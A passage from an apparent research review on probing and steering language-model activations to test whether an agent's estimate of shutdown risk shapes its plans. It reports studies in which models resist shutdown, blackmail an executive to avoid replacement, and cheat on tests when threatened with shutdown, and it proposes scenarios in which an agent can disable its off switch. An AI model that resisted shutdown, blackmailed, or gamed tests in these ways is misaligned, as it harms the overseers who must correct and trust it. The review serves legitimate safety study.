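Prompts give the most convincing evidence when the model has to work out the risk. Suppose the operators will shut the agent down only if two sensors disagree. A linear probe given the two readings separately can do no better than chance, so if a probe on the activations succeeds, the model has probably combined the readings itself. Sobotka and colleagues ran a similar check by training the same kind of linear probe directly on the information in the prompt. For two of the hidden facts, the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, this probe stayed near chance. The probes on activations did much better, which indicates that the models had computed something beyond what the prompt stated.

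Varying the wording matters when computing the direction as well as when testing it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed each pair around the same task text. Noël compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. If the same is true of shutdown prompts, a direction computed from a single sentence about operators and noon will mostly reflect that sentence.

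Averaging over wordings helps because the parts specific to each wording tend to cancel. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably takes about nine or ten wordings under favorable assumptions, but current studies typically use one. Nine or ten is also a reasonable minimum for finding a shutdown direction, with several more wordings held back for testing.

Noël also trained a classifier only on which words occurred in each prompt of a widely used evaluation-awareness test set. It separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A shutdown study can run the same check before examining activations. If the words alone separate high-risk prompts from low-risk ones, a high probe score on those prompts is weak evidence that the model represents the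 risk.

### Control tasks

Even with good prompts, a flexible probe may memorize its training examples instead of reading something the model has represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the language model corresponds to these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

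A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was as accurate on real parts of speech, but it could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorizing. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Researchers who choose a layer by accuracy alone may therefore pick one where memorizing is easier.

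*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by memorizing each word's tag, and the task looks little like language. Researchers still use such controls, but now tend to design them around the shortcut they are worried about. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checks whether probes exploit a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

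In a shutdown study, the probe's likely shortcut is recognizing the scenario. One control for this would assign each scenario a random probability and train the same probe to predict it. Another would shuffle the stated probabilities among the prompts of each scenario. If the real probe does little better than the control probes, it has not isolated shutdown likelihood.

A difference of means has no training to randomize, so Noël adapted the method by flipping the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging, which gives directions that carry no information about the concept. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores when tested on four models from a published study of evaluation awareness, under two prompt formats. One reason is that the published study reported the best score over all layers, and even a meaningless direction will do well at some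 layer, given enough layers. Researchers should therefore choose the layer using one set of prompts and report the score on another.

### Asking the model for its estimate

Once researchers have a candidate direction, they need a manipulation check to test whether steering along it changes the model's estimate of shutdown likelihood. An obvious check is to ask the model to estimate the likelihood of shutdown with and without steering. Taking the reading along the same direction again would not show this, because steering raises that reading whatever the direction represents.

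Asking a model about its internal state can change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for four states, including happiness and focus, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. During conversations, they asked each model to rate the same states from 0 to 9. Asking for a rating shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with simply continuing the conversation. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. Where ratings and probe readings were significantly related, the reading taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in the ratings, while the reading taken before it explained only 2.0%.

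Researchers should ask for the shutdown estimate in a separate copy of the run, so that the question doesn't affect the plan they will compare. They should ask the same question with and without steering, so that any disturbance from asking affects both answers equally. The estimate the agent gives when asked may still differ from its estimate while planning.

Steering moved the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But when Martorell and Bianchi also steered two of the models along 20 random directions of the same size, only four of the eight probe directions had a larger effect than every random one. The ratings were also not specific, since a rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the probes for the other three in only 9 of 32 cases.

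A stated shutdown estimate could have the same weaknesses, so a good check includes questions whose answers steering should not change, such as the chance of rain or of another server failing. It should also include a question about the probability that the agent will still be running after noon. If steering raises both this probability and the shutdown estimate, the direction probably just makes the model give larger numbers.

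An intervention may have changed the model's estimate even if its stated answer stays the same, because models do not always report what their activations encode. In the games studied by Sobotka and colleagues, probes recovered hidden facts more accurately than the models' own answers did in four of five comparisons. Researchers can therefore add a second measurement, such as a probe at a later layer trained on different wordings. If the later probe's output and the stated answer both change, and unrelated answers do not, researchers have good reason to think the intervention changed the estimate.

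### When a readable direction does not steer

A direction can pass all the reading tests and still play no part in the agent's plans. In Cacioli's results, for example, changing the number direction at early layers had about four times the effect on comparisons that changing random directions did. At the later layers where number sizes were laid out most clearly, it had only 1.2 times the effect.

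Yap's study illustrates the problem in a working agent built on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The agent could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap chose five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference, and risk calibration, which here meant a willingness to try new approaches and act under uncertainty. For each trait, Yap wrote prompts meant to bring it out and matching prompts meant to suppress it, then computed a direction from SAE features. Yap ran 50 scenarios without steering and under 35 steering conditions, for 1,800 rollouts (complete runs of the agent).

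Steering toward autonomy worked well. Without steering, the agent asked the user for help about once per scenario and made 0.3 other tool calls. At twice the basic steering strength, it hardly ever asked for help and made 2.1 other calls, an increase of 1.01 standard deviations.

The directions for risk calibration and tool use came from the same layer and the same SAE. Probes predicted the two traits almost equally well (R² of 0.795 for risk calibration and 0.792 for tool use), and the directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity of −0.017). Yet steering toward tool use made the agent act more, with an effect size of 0.39 on calls other than asking for help. Steering with the risk-calibration direction had an effect of 0.00 at best on the same measure, and mostly made the agent ask for help less often without doing anything else.

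Pushing the model along the risk-calibration direction clearly reduced the agent's requests for help, so Yap's conclusion that the direction is causally inert is too strong. It also slightly raised the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files, with an effect size of 0.40, although this would not be significant after Yap's correction for the number of conditions tested. A safer reading is that the probe learned to tell bold prompts from cautious ones, and that pushing along this difference did not make the agent bolder. Yap measured only tool calls and so did not check whether the model's attitude to risk had changed.

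A supposed shutdown-risk direction could fail in the same way. A probe might predict the stated chance of shutdown with an R² of 0.8, yet steering along the direction might not change the agent's plans. This could happen if the direction encodes the prompt's description of shutdown and later layers use some other representation. The result could be mistaken for indifference to shutdown.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In Yap's experiments, all five directions mainly moved the agent along a single axis, from deferring to the user toward acting alone. The persistence and risk-calibration directions raised the autonomy score by 1.29 standard deviations, more than the autonomy direction did (0.94). Part of this comes from Yap's scoring, which counted any run in which the agent asked the user nothing as autonomous, even if the agent did nothing at all. The number of tool calls other than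 questions to the user barely rose under those two directions. It rose clearly under the autonomy, tool-use and deference directions, so the case for a shared axis is stronger for those three.

If a shutdown-risk direction also moved this axis, an agent steered toward high risk might start changing files without consulting its operators. That would look like resistance to shutdown even if the agent's estimate of shutdown risk had no effect on its plan. Researchers can test for this by steering with directions for unrelated traits. If an autonomy direction changes the plan in the same way, the change is weak evidence that the plan depends on shutdown risk. They should also give the steered agent tasks in which shutdown is irrelevant and check that it behaves normally.

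#### Overlap with unrelated traits

Unintended effects like these are common, and the geometry of the directions sometimes predicts them. Li and colleagues steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy and openness, then tested them with harmful requests and simple jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attacks' success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. For one type of attack, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the direction for refusing requests accounted for at least 85% of the variation in this effect in five of the six models. Removing the vector's component along the refusal direction reduced the side effect.

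Steering vectors for traits related to shutdown have side effects too. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, steered models toward corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. With one type of steering vector, Gemma-3-4B complied with 42% of the harmful requests in three test datasets. They cut this to 14% by training a replacement for part of the steered layer, with a penalty for such side effects.

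A shutdown direction *v* may overlap with directions for refusal, fear or deference. If *r* is one of these directions, scaled to length one, researchers can remove the overlap by computing *v* − (*v*·*r*)*r* and rescaling the result to length one. They can then repeat the experiment with the new direction. If the effect on the agent's plans disappears, the overlap may have caused the effect. However, the removed part may also have carried some of the shutdown estimate, so researchers also need to repeat the manipulation check.

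Directions with low cosine similarity may not have separate effects. The largest similarity between any two of Yap's directions was 0.086, yet the directions still pushed behavior the same way. Most of them came from different layers, which makes their similarities hard to interpret, but the risk-calibration and tool-use directions came from the same layer. Researchers therefore have to measure side effects on behavior as well as the similarity between directions.

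#### When to apply the direction

Yap also tested adding the autonomy direction at different times. Adding it only while the model read its prompt had an effect size of 0.61 on tool calls other than asking for help, compared with 1.01 when Yap added it throughout. Adding it at the same strength only while the model generated text had no measurable effect (0.02). Yap infers that, while reading the prompt, the model commits to either asking for help or acting. This may be particular to the model's design, since three-quarters of its layers use a form of running memory instead of standard attention. Yap also tested generation-only steering for just one trait. Still, an experimenter who adds a shutdown direction only while an agent writes its plan could find no effect because the agent has already made its choice.

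## How steering can show that a represented probability drives a choice

Timing is one of several settings that affect the result of a steering experiment. The operation itself is simple. At a chosen layer and token position, researchers replace the activation h with

h′ = h + a*v*,

where *v* is the direction, with length one, and a is the strength. The rest of the network then runs as usual on the altered activation. If *v* encodes shutdown likelihood, a positive a should raise the model's shutdown estimate and a negative a should lower it.

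### Choosing the settings

Steering works only at layers and positions where later computation uses the represented quantity. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, while it rated its confidence in an answer it had given. The ratings changed when they steered at the line break right after the answer, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, and at the colon right before the rating, most strongly in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect, although probes could decode confidence there too. An experimenter who tried only that token would have wrongly concluded that the ratings do not depend on represented confidence. A shutdown study should therefore search many layers and positions, using scenarios that are not part of the main comparison.

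Researchers should set the strength relative to the length, or norm, of the activation, because this length varies a lot between layers and models. Adding 15 units changes an activation of length 50 by 30%, but one of length 500 by only 3%. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets a = α|h|, where α is the ratio of the added vector's length to the activation's, and tries values of α from 0 to 1. The two abstention experiments described below used values of α no higher than 0.12.

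Steering in both directions helps distinguish control from disruption. If an agent's plans depend on its estimate of shutdown risk, and steering one way makes it save its work more often, steering the other way should make it save less often. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, ran this check on gambling decisions. People tend to take more risk while a loss is still open and less once it is settled. They found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated settled outcomes from open ones, and steered along it while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by about 7 francs when they steered toward "settled" and by about 12 when they steered equally hard toward "open". Both averages rose and the median change was zero each time, so the direction was not controlling the wager.

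Walsh and Barkett conclude that a model can encode a variable without relying on it. However, steering also had little effect on how often the model classified outcomes as settled when asked. Pushing a slightly different version of the direction toward "settled" raised the share of scenarios it labeled that way only from 14% to 20%. In a shutdown experiment, a similar result would be close to a failed manipulation check.

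Testing only one steering strength can also mislead. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives mathematically that, as the strength grows, the probabilities of most next tokens rise to a peak and then fall. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar curve in experiments. Steering brought out most traits best at low to moderate strengths, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant as the strength increased. Researchers who tested one strength below the peak and one above it might see no difference between them. They should report the whole dose-response curve, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and rely mainly on the range in which the agent still works normally.

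Steering experiments need a random-direction control, which applies the same intervention at the same size along an arbitrary direction, even when positive and negative steering have clearly opposite effects. Reversing the sign of any small change to an activation roughly reverses its effect, so a meaningless direction can also raise a choice's probability with one sign and lower it with the other. Repeating the experiment with many random directions shows how large such accidental effects are.

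### An experiment on confidence and abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete example of this design. It tests whether a model's confidence that its answer is correct determines whether it answers or abstains. Like shutdown likelihood, confidence is a probability that a model could represent without using.

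The study had four phases:

1. Models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option, after rescaling the probabilities so that they better matched how often the answers were right.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.
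3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B toward higher or lower confidence and recorded how often it abstained.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%.

In phase 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from phase 1 predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, compared with about 38% for Gemma. In phase 4, GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its phase 1 confidence still helped predict which questions it would skip. These results suggest that abstention depends on both a confidence estimate and a rule for acting on it.

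To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers built a steering vector from Gemma's activations in phase 2, at the last token of the prompt. For each question, they computed the margin

m = (highest probability among the four answers) − (probability of abstaining).

They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so that the groups would differ in confidence rather than accuracy. They selected 25 of the 75 questions with the highest margins and 25 of the 75 with the lowest, balancing which of the four options Gemma had chosen. Confidence averaged 0.64 in the high group and 0.29 in the low group. They then subtracted the low group's mean activation from the high group's to get the vector.

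They scaled this vector to 3% of the activation's length, multiplied it by 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, and added or subtracted it at the last token of the prompt. They then tested Gemma on 500 questions not used to build the vector. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, this rate rose steadily to 66.5% as they steered harder toward low confidence, and fell steadily to 7.0% as they steered harder toward high confidence.

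Gemma also kept working normally. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share of questions it answered rose from a third to 93%. One would expect a small drop if steering made Gemma answer questions it would otherwise have skipped. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the vector controls abstention, but it doesn't show whether the vector does so by changing confidence.

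### Separating the estimate from the decision rule

Steering could reduce abstention by making Gemma more confident, or by making it more willing to answer at the same level of confidence. Mediation analysis is a statistical method for dividing an effect among such routes. Kumaran and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They measured how far steering shifted confidence on each question, compared with an unsteered run. They defined this shift as the change in the highest answer probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. On average, it rose by 0.11 per unit of steering strength.
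2. They fitted one curve relating confidence to abstention in unsteered runs and another in steered runs. The gap between the curves, at the confidence Gemma had on a given question, measured the change in its decision rule.
3. They predicted abstention from the steering strength, the confidence shift and the rule change together. With the other two held fixed, a confidence shift of 1 lowered the log-odds of abstaining (the logarithm of the odds) by 5.15.
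4. They multiplied the effects along each route. The route through confidence came to −0.55 per unit of steering, which is 0.11 × −5.15 before rounding. The route through the decision rule came to −0.22.

The total effect of steering was −0.82. Dividing by this total gives 67.1% for changed confidence and 26.2% for the changed decision rule.

A direct effect of −0.32, equal to 39% of the total, remained after the researchers accounted for both routes, even though the percentages for the two routes add up to 93%. The three parts exceed the total because effects in this kind of regression are not additive, so the percentages are best used to compare the two routes.

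#### The assumptions

*Causal mediation analysis*, a 2025 primer, lists the assumptions needed for a causal interpretation. The intervention must come before the mediator (here, the change in confidence or in the rule), and the mediator must come before the outcome. No unmeasured factor may influence any two of the three. The intervention also must not change any other factor that affects both the mediator and the outcome.

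The researchers chose the steering strength and applied every strength to every question, so no property of the questions can explain differences in strength. But they did not choose how much confidence shifted at a given strength, and whatever made it shift more on some questions may also have affected abstention. Controlling for question difficulty, an obvious candidate, left the share through confidence at 71.0%. The last assumption is harder to defend because, if the vector made Gemma more cautious in general, that could have reduced its confidence and independently made it abstain.

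It is also doubtful that the confidence shift came before the choice. Gemma replied with a single digit, and the researchers calculated the confidence shift from the same output probabilities that determined this digit. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained when the digit 5 was more probable than any answer. The confidence measure therefore partly includes the choice it is supposed to explain.

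Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.40 and abstaining has 0.30. A vector that merely favors the digit 5, the label for abstaining, might raise abstaining to 0.45 and lower the best answer to 0.31. Gemma would then abstain, and the measured confidence shift would be (0.31 − 0.40) − (0.45 − 0.30) = −0.24, even if Gemma's assessment of the answer had not changed. A better test would be to steer Gemma on the version of the question without an abstention option and measure its confidence there.

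### Whether the vector carries the decision

The steering vector may also encode an inclination to abstain, so adding it could change the decision without changing confidence. The activations used to build it came from runs in which Gemma was deciding whether to abstain, and the margin used to rank them includes the probability of abstaining. That probability averaged 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. Kumaran and colleagues chose these runs because they wanted the confidence signal that Gemma uses when it decides.

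Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had two open models play betting games and built a vector from the difference between rounds with bold bets and rounds with cautious ones. Adding this vector made the models bet a larger share of their balance, with a larger effect than random vectors of the same size, and removing it made them bet less. The researchers also steered along the direction that a probe used to predict how aggressively a model was betting, but this had no more effect than steering along a random direction.

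The comparison somewhat favors the vector built from bets, because the researchers steered at the layers where this changed bets most, and the probe was trained on a different layer. Still, the experiment shows that a vector built from a model's choices can change those choices without revealing what the model bases them on.

#### Orthogonalized steering

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), Gemma 4 31B first answered a question. A later prompt showed it the answer again and had it choose whether to give that answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran built two vectors from activations recorded right after the first answer, before Gemma had been told that it could abstain. One vector was for verbal confidence, the rating Gemma gives when asked, and the other was for the probability it had assigned to its answer. Kumaran built each vector by comparing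 activations from the 100 questions that ranked highest on the measure with those from the 100 that ranked lowest.

The two vectors overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40. Kumaran separated them with the same subtraction that can remove refusal from a shutdown direction. For example, if the verbal-confidence vector is (3, 4) and the answer-probability vector points along (1, 0), subtracting the shared part, (3, 0), leaves a remainder of (0, 4). Steering with such a remainder is called orthogonalized steering. Adding the remainder to an activation does not change the reading along the answer-probability vector at that layer, so its effect cannot come from directly changing that reading.

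Kumaran scaled the remainder to 12% of the activation's length and added it at the last token of the abstention prompt, on 200 questions not used to build the vectors. Steering toward low verbal confidence made Gemma abstain more. Steering toward high verbal confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma already rarely abstained. Steering with the answer-probability vector, after removing its overlap with verbal confidence, also changed abstention, so each signal seems to have some influence of its own. Kumaran did not try this in Gemma 3 27B, where the similarity reached about 0.80. At that level, the subtraction leaves only 36% of a vector's squared length.

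Building the vectors earlier does not fully answer the objection. A probe on the activations right after the answer predicted Gemma's later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.94, but the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer. If so, a vector built from verbal confidence may still encode whether Gemma will abstain, even if it is built before Gemma is asked to decide.

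### A proposed version for shutdown

A similar experiment could test whether an agent's estimate of shutdown likelihood drives its plans. The proposed experiment would replace confidence with this estimate and abstention with a choice of plan.

| Phase | Confidence study | Proposed shutdown study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models answer with no way to abstain, and researchers measure their confidence | The agent reads evidence about a possible shutdown but has no plans to choose from, and researchers ask for its shutdown estimate in a separate copy of the run |
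| 2 | The same questions with an option to abstain | The same scenarios with a choice between carrying on, saving work and disabling the switch |
| 3 | Steering toward higher or lower confidence | Steering toward a higher or lower shutdown estimate |
| 4 | Instructions to abstain below a stated level of confidence | Instructions to save work if the chance of shutdown exceeds a stated level |

The confidence study's prompts told models to abstain when they saw no clearly correct answer, so its results partly show that models follow instructions. In phases 2 and 3 of the shutdown version, the prompt should not tell the agent how to respond to the risk. Otherwise an agent indifferent to shutdown might save its work just because it was told to.

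Phase 4 would check whether the intervention can work at all. Suppose the agent is told to save its work when shutdown risk exceeds 30%, and steering changes how often it saves, but steering changes nothing without that instruction. A failed intervention is then a less likely explanation for the unchanged plans, and it is more plausible that the agent is indifferent to shutdown. The agent may still be overlooking the risk when it has no instruction, because the instruction itself draws attention to the risk.

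#### Keeping the plan out of the direction

Researchers should compute the direction from activations recorded before the agent learns its options. They could also use only scenarios in which the agent later chose the same plan, much as Kumaran and colleagues used only questions that Gemma answered correctly. They should ask for the shutdown estimate without offering a choice of plan, because an agent that has decided to disable the switch has good reason to think shutdown is unlikely.

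As a further check, researchers could find the direction that separates scenarios in which the agent disables the switch from scenarios with the same shutdown risk in which it carries on, then remove that component from the shutdown direction. If steering with what remains still changes the plan, the case that the plan depends on the estimate is stronger. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the two directions may overlap because the agent bases its plan on the estimate.

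#### What each route would mean

The earlier example of plan A, carrying on, and plan B, disabling the switch, shows what mediation analysis should find. With the same values and choice rule as before, and a shutdown probability of *p*, an ordinary agent's log-odds of choosing B are

9 − 10(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1.

For an indifferent agent, A is always worth 10, so the log-odds are always −1. If each unit of steering raises the estimate by 0.05, its effect through the estimate is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the ordinary agent and 0.05 × 0 = 0 for the indifferent one. The effect would also be zero for an inattentive agent.

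| Route from steering to plan | Example | Bearing on indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Changed estimate | The agent thinks shutdown is more likely, so it saves its work | Evidence against strict indifference, if the value of the task itself has not changed |
| Changed decision rule | The agent's estimate stays at 10%, but it becomes more willing to disable the switch | Weak evidence, because the vector may have made the agent bolder in general |
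| Direct effect | The vector favors plan B without changing the estimate or the rule | No evidence about the agent's attitude to shutdown |

A change in the decision rule doesn't by itself show that the agent was already using its estimate. If steering makes the agent more likely to disable the switch by the same amount at every estimate, an indifferent agent could show the same change. If steering instead makes the agent respond more strongly to its estimate, researchers have to check whether it responded to the estimate before steering, because otherwise the steering may have created the dependence.

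The regression can separate the effect of the estimate from the effect of steering strength only if the estimate also varies for reasons other than steering. If every estimate started at the same value and rose by exactly 0.05 with each unit of steering, researchers could not tell from the data whether the steering strength or the estimate had changed the plan. Researchers therefore need scenarios with different levels of risk at each steering strength.

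Researchers could also compare two ways of reaching the same estimate. In one group of runs, the evidence points to a 10% risk and steering raises the agent's estimate to 30%. In the other, the evidence points to a 30% risk without steering. If only the estimate matters, the agent should choose each plan about equally often in both groups. If it disables the switch much more often in the steered group, the steering vector probably encodes something besides shutdown likelihood.

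In the confidence study, Gemma made its choice in a single token, whereas an agent may reconsider its plan many times over a long run. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether steering works when a model's uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning. A first shutdown experiment could therefore have the agent choose from a short numbered list of plans, with the numbers shuffled so that a steering vector cannot appear to work by favoring one digit. Researchers could then test whether the same steering changes what the agent does over a full task.

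## Steering experiments in shutdown and replacement scenarios

Several research groups have steered language models that face shutdown or replacement. They changed the model's attitude to shutdown, its representations of emotions, its trust in what it reads, or its preference between two answers. None of them tried to change the model's estimate of how likely shutdown is. Their results are still useful because they show how many other quantities can change the same behavior, and some of the experiments need only one extra measurement to test whether the behavior depends on that estimate.

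### Questions about survival

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built a "survival instinct" vector for Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They used 903 two-choice questions, such as whether to consent to being shut down. For each question, they appended each answer in turn and recorded the model's activations at the answer letter. They then averaged the differences between the two answers' activations across all the questions.

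They then steered the 13B model while it answered 50 new questions. Despite the vector's name, the target answer was the one that accepts shutdown. Its average probability was 0.35 without steering, 0.63 with the vector added and 0.28 with it subtracted. In the 7B model, adding the vector produced an answer that invited people to unplug it, and subtracting the vector produced one that withheld consent. The effect on free-form answers was modest. On a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-4 rated the 7B model's acceptance of shutdown at 4.75 without steering, 5.66 with the vector added and 4.28 with it subtracted.

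This vector mostly captures the difference between accepting and refusing shutdown, so it does not isolate shutdown likelihood. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so anything the question implies about the chance of shutdown cancels out. Because consenting to a shutdown makes it more likely, the vector may also slightly reflect the model's estimate of that chance, but the experiment could not separate the estimate from the model's attitude toward shutdown.

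Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, steered the same attitude in a newer model. They used synthetic stories to build steering vectors for 1,036 pairs of contrasting concepts, and one example steers between accepting and resisting shutdown. They told Qwen3-8B that it would be permanently shut down in one minute and asked whether that was okay. Without steering, the model would not agree. Steered toward acceptance, it called the shutdown a "beautiful way to end our conversation". Steered toward resistance, it wrote that it was not going to be shut down, then fell into a loop of short sentences denying that it had feelings, thoughts or opinions.

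The loop suggests that the steering was too strong. The added vector was 50% as long as a typical activation at that layer, compared with at most 12% in the abstention experiments. This is also a single example, and its prompt presents the shutdown as certain, which leaves the model little risk to estimate.

### Emotion vectors and blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments in which a model could act to prevent its replacement. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories back through the model and used its activations to compute a vector for each emotion.

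In the main test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails reveal that another AI system is about to replace Alex, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The reading along the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned about the urgency ("only 7 minutes remain") and decided to blackmail the executive. The reading returned to normal when the model resumed sending ordinary emails.

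The researchers then steered an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme responses, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

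Two other emotions had less obvious effects. Moderate "anger" increased blackmail, but with strong "anger" the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. An experimenter who counted only blackmail might have concluded that strong anger made the model less hostile. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, possibly because it removed the model's hesitation. The blackmail rate can therefore rise without any sign that the model has become more worried about its replacement.

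The "desperate" vector comes from stories about fictional characters, and it also became active when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, so it is not a measure of shutdown likelihood. Steering with it could still have raised the model's shutdown estimate as a side effect, or it could have left the estimate unchanged and made the model more likely to take extreme measures. Either effect would increase the blackmail rate, and a manipulation check would have helped to tell them apart.

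#### Tests on open models

*Gemotions*, a replication project, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 4 31B with 171,000 stories. It then ran the blackmail scenario 100 times in each of four conditions. The model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 82% with "calm" added, 89% with "desperate" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted.

The order of these rates matches the original result, but the evidence is weak. With 100 runs per condition, the difference between two rates has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 percentage points. The differences from the unsteered rate are only 3 to 5 points, and even the 9-point gap between adding and subtracting "calm" falls just short of statistical significance. The unsteered rate was also so high that steering had little room to raise it, and the project had no control condition that steered with a random direction.

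*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post on LessWrong, describes a test on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. The forum's automated screening rejected the post under its rule against text written with help from language models, so its results deserve extra caution. In the scenario, a coding assistant has failed a test seven times and faces shutdown if its eighth attempt fails. It can try to solve the problem honestly or use a forbidden shortcut. The author steered the model with a combination of "calm" and "confident" vectors and counted how often it cheated, with 50 runs per condition.

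| Available shortcut | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a variable that marks the solution as verified | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copy a stored answer | 0% | 46% | 8% |
| Report success to a verification service | Not tested | 56% | 43% |

In the first task, steering toward calm and confidence increased cheating, and steering the other way reduced it. In the second task, steering in either direction sharply reduced cheating, so it seems more likely to have disrupted the agent than to have controlled whether it cheated. The 13-point drop in the third task is too small to trust, because an AI judge decided which runs counted as cheating, and the author estimates that only gaps above about 15 points would hold up under a different judge.

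Even the first result is hard to explain. Adding the "calm" vector alone left the cheating rate at 22%, although it pointed in almost the same direction as the "confident" vector (cosine similarity 0.88). It is also unclear why the combined vector would have opposite effects on two ways of cheating at the same task.

A vector built from stories about authorized and unauthorized actions worked more consistently, changing the cheating rate in the expected direction in seven of nine tests. In one version of the third task, the rate was 65% without steering, 20% when the author subtracted the vector and 72% when he or she added it. A model's behavior under a shutdown threat can therefore depend heavily on a representation related to permission.

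The author also trained probes to predict cheating from activations at the end of the prompt. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 on conditions they had seen in training but fell to chance on new ones. They had learned to recognize the scenario and how often the model cheated in it. Control tasks can expose this shortcut.

Every version of the task included the same shutdown threat, so the model may have cheated to avoid shutdown or only to pass the test. An experimenter could distinguish these motives by keeping the test the same and varying the stated chance that failure leads to shutdown.

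### Emotions or situations?

Anthropic describes its vectors as evidence of "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behavior, modeled on human emotions, that arise from the model's representations of emotion concepts. It does not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) uses findings from neuroscience to question the comparison, since human emotions have variable neural signatures while the vectors found in Claude are consistent and discrete. The vectors also change the model's output without the broad shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that characterize emotions in living things. This criticism mainly concerns whether "emotion" is the right word, and a vector could affect blackmail whatever it is called.

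Peiris (2026) raises an objection in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that matters more for interpreting the steering results. Peiris suggests that the model may represent features of its situation, such as how tightly it is constrained, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo its actions. People often describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from emotional stories will pick up some of these features too. The "desperate" vector might then be a proxy for something like "an agent with few options left".

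Steering alone cannot show whether a vector changes behavior through the emotion or the situation it represents. Suppose the "desperate" vector is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number represents an emotion and the second a situation. Adding five times this vector raises the emotion reading by 4 and the situation reading by 3. If the model then blackmails more often, either increase could be the cause.

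#### The evidence for situations

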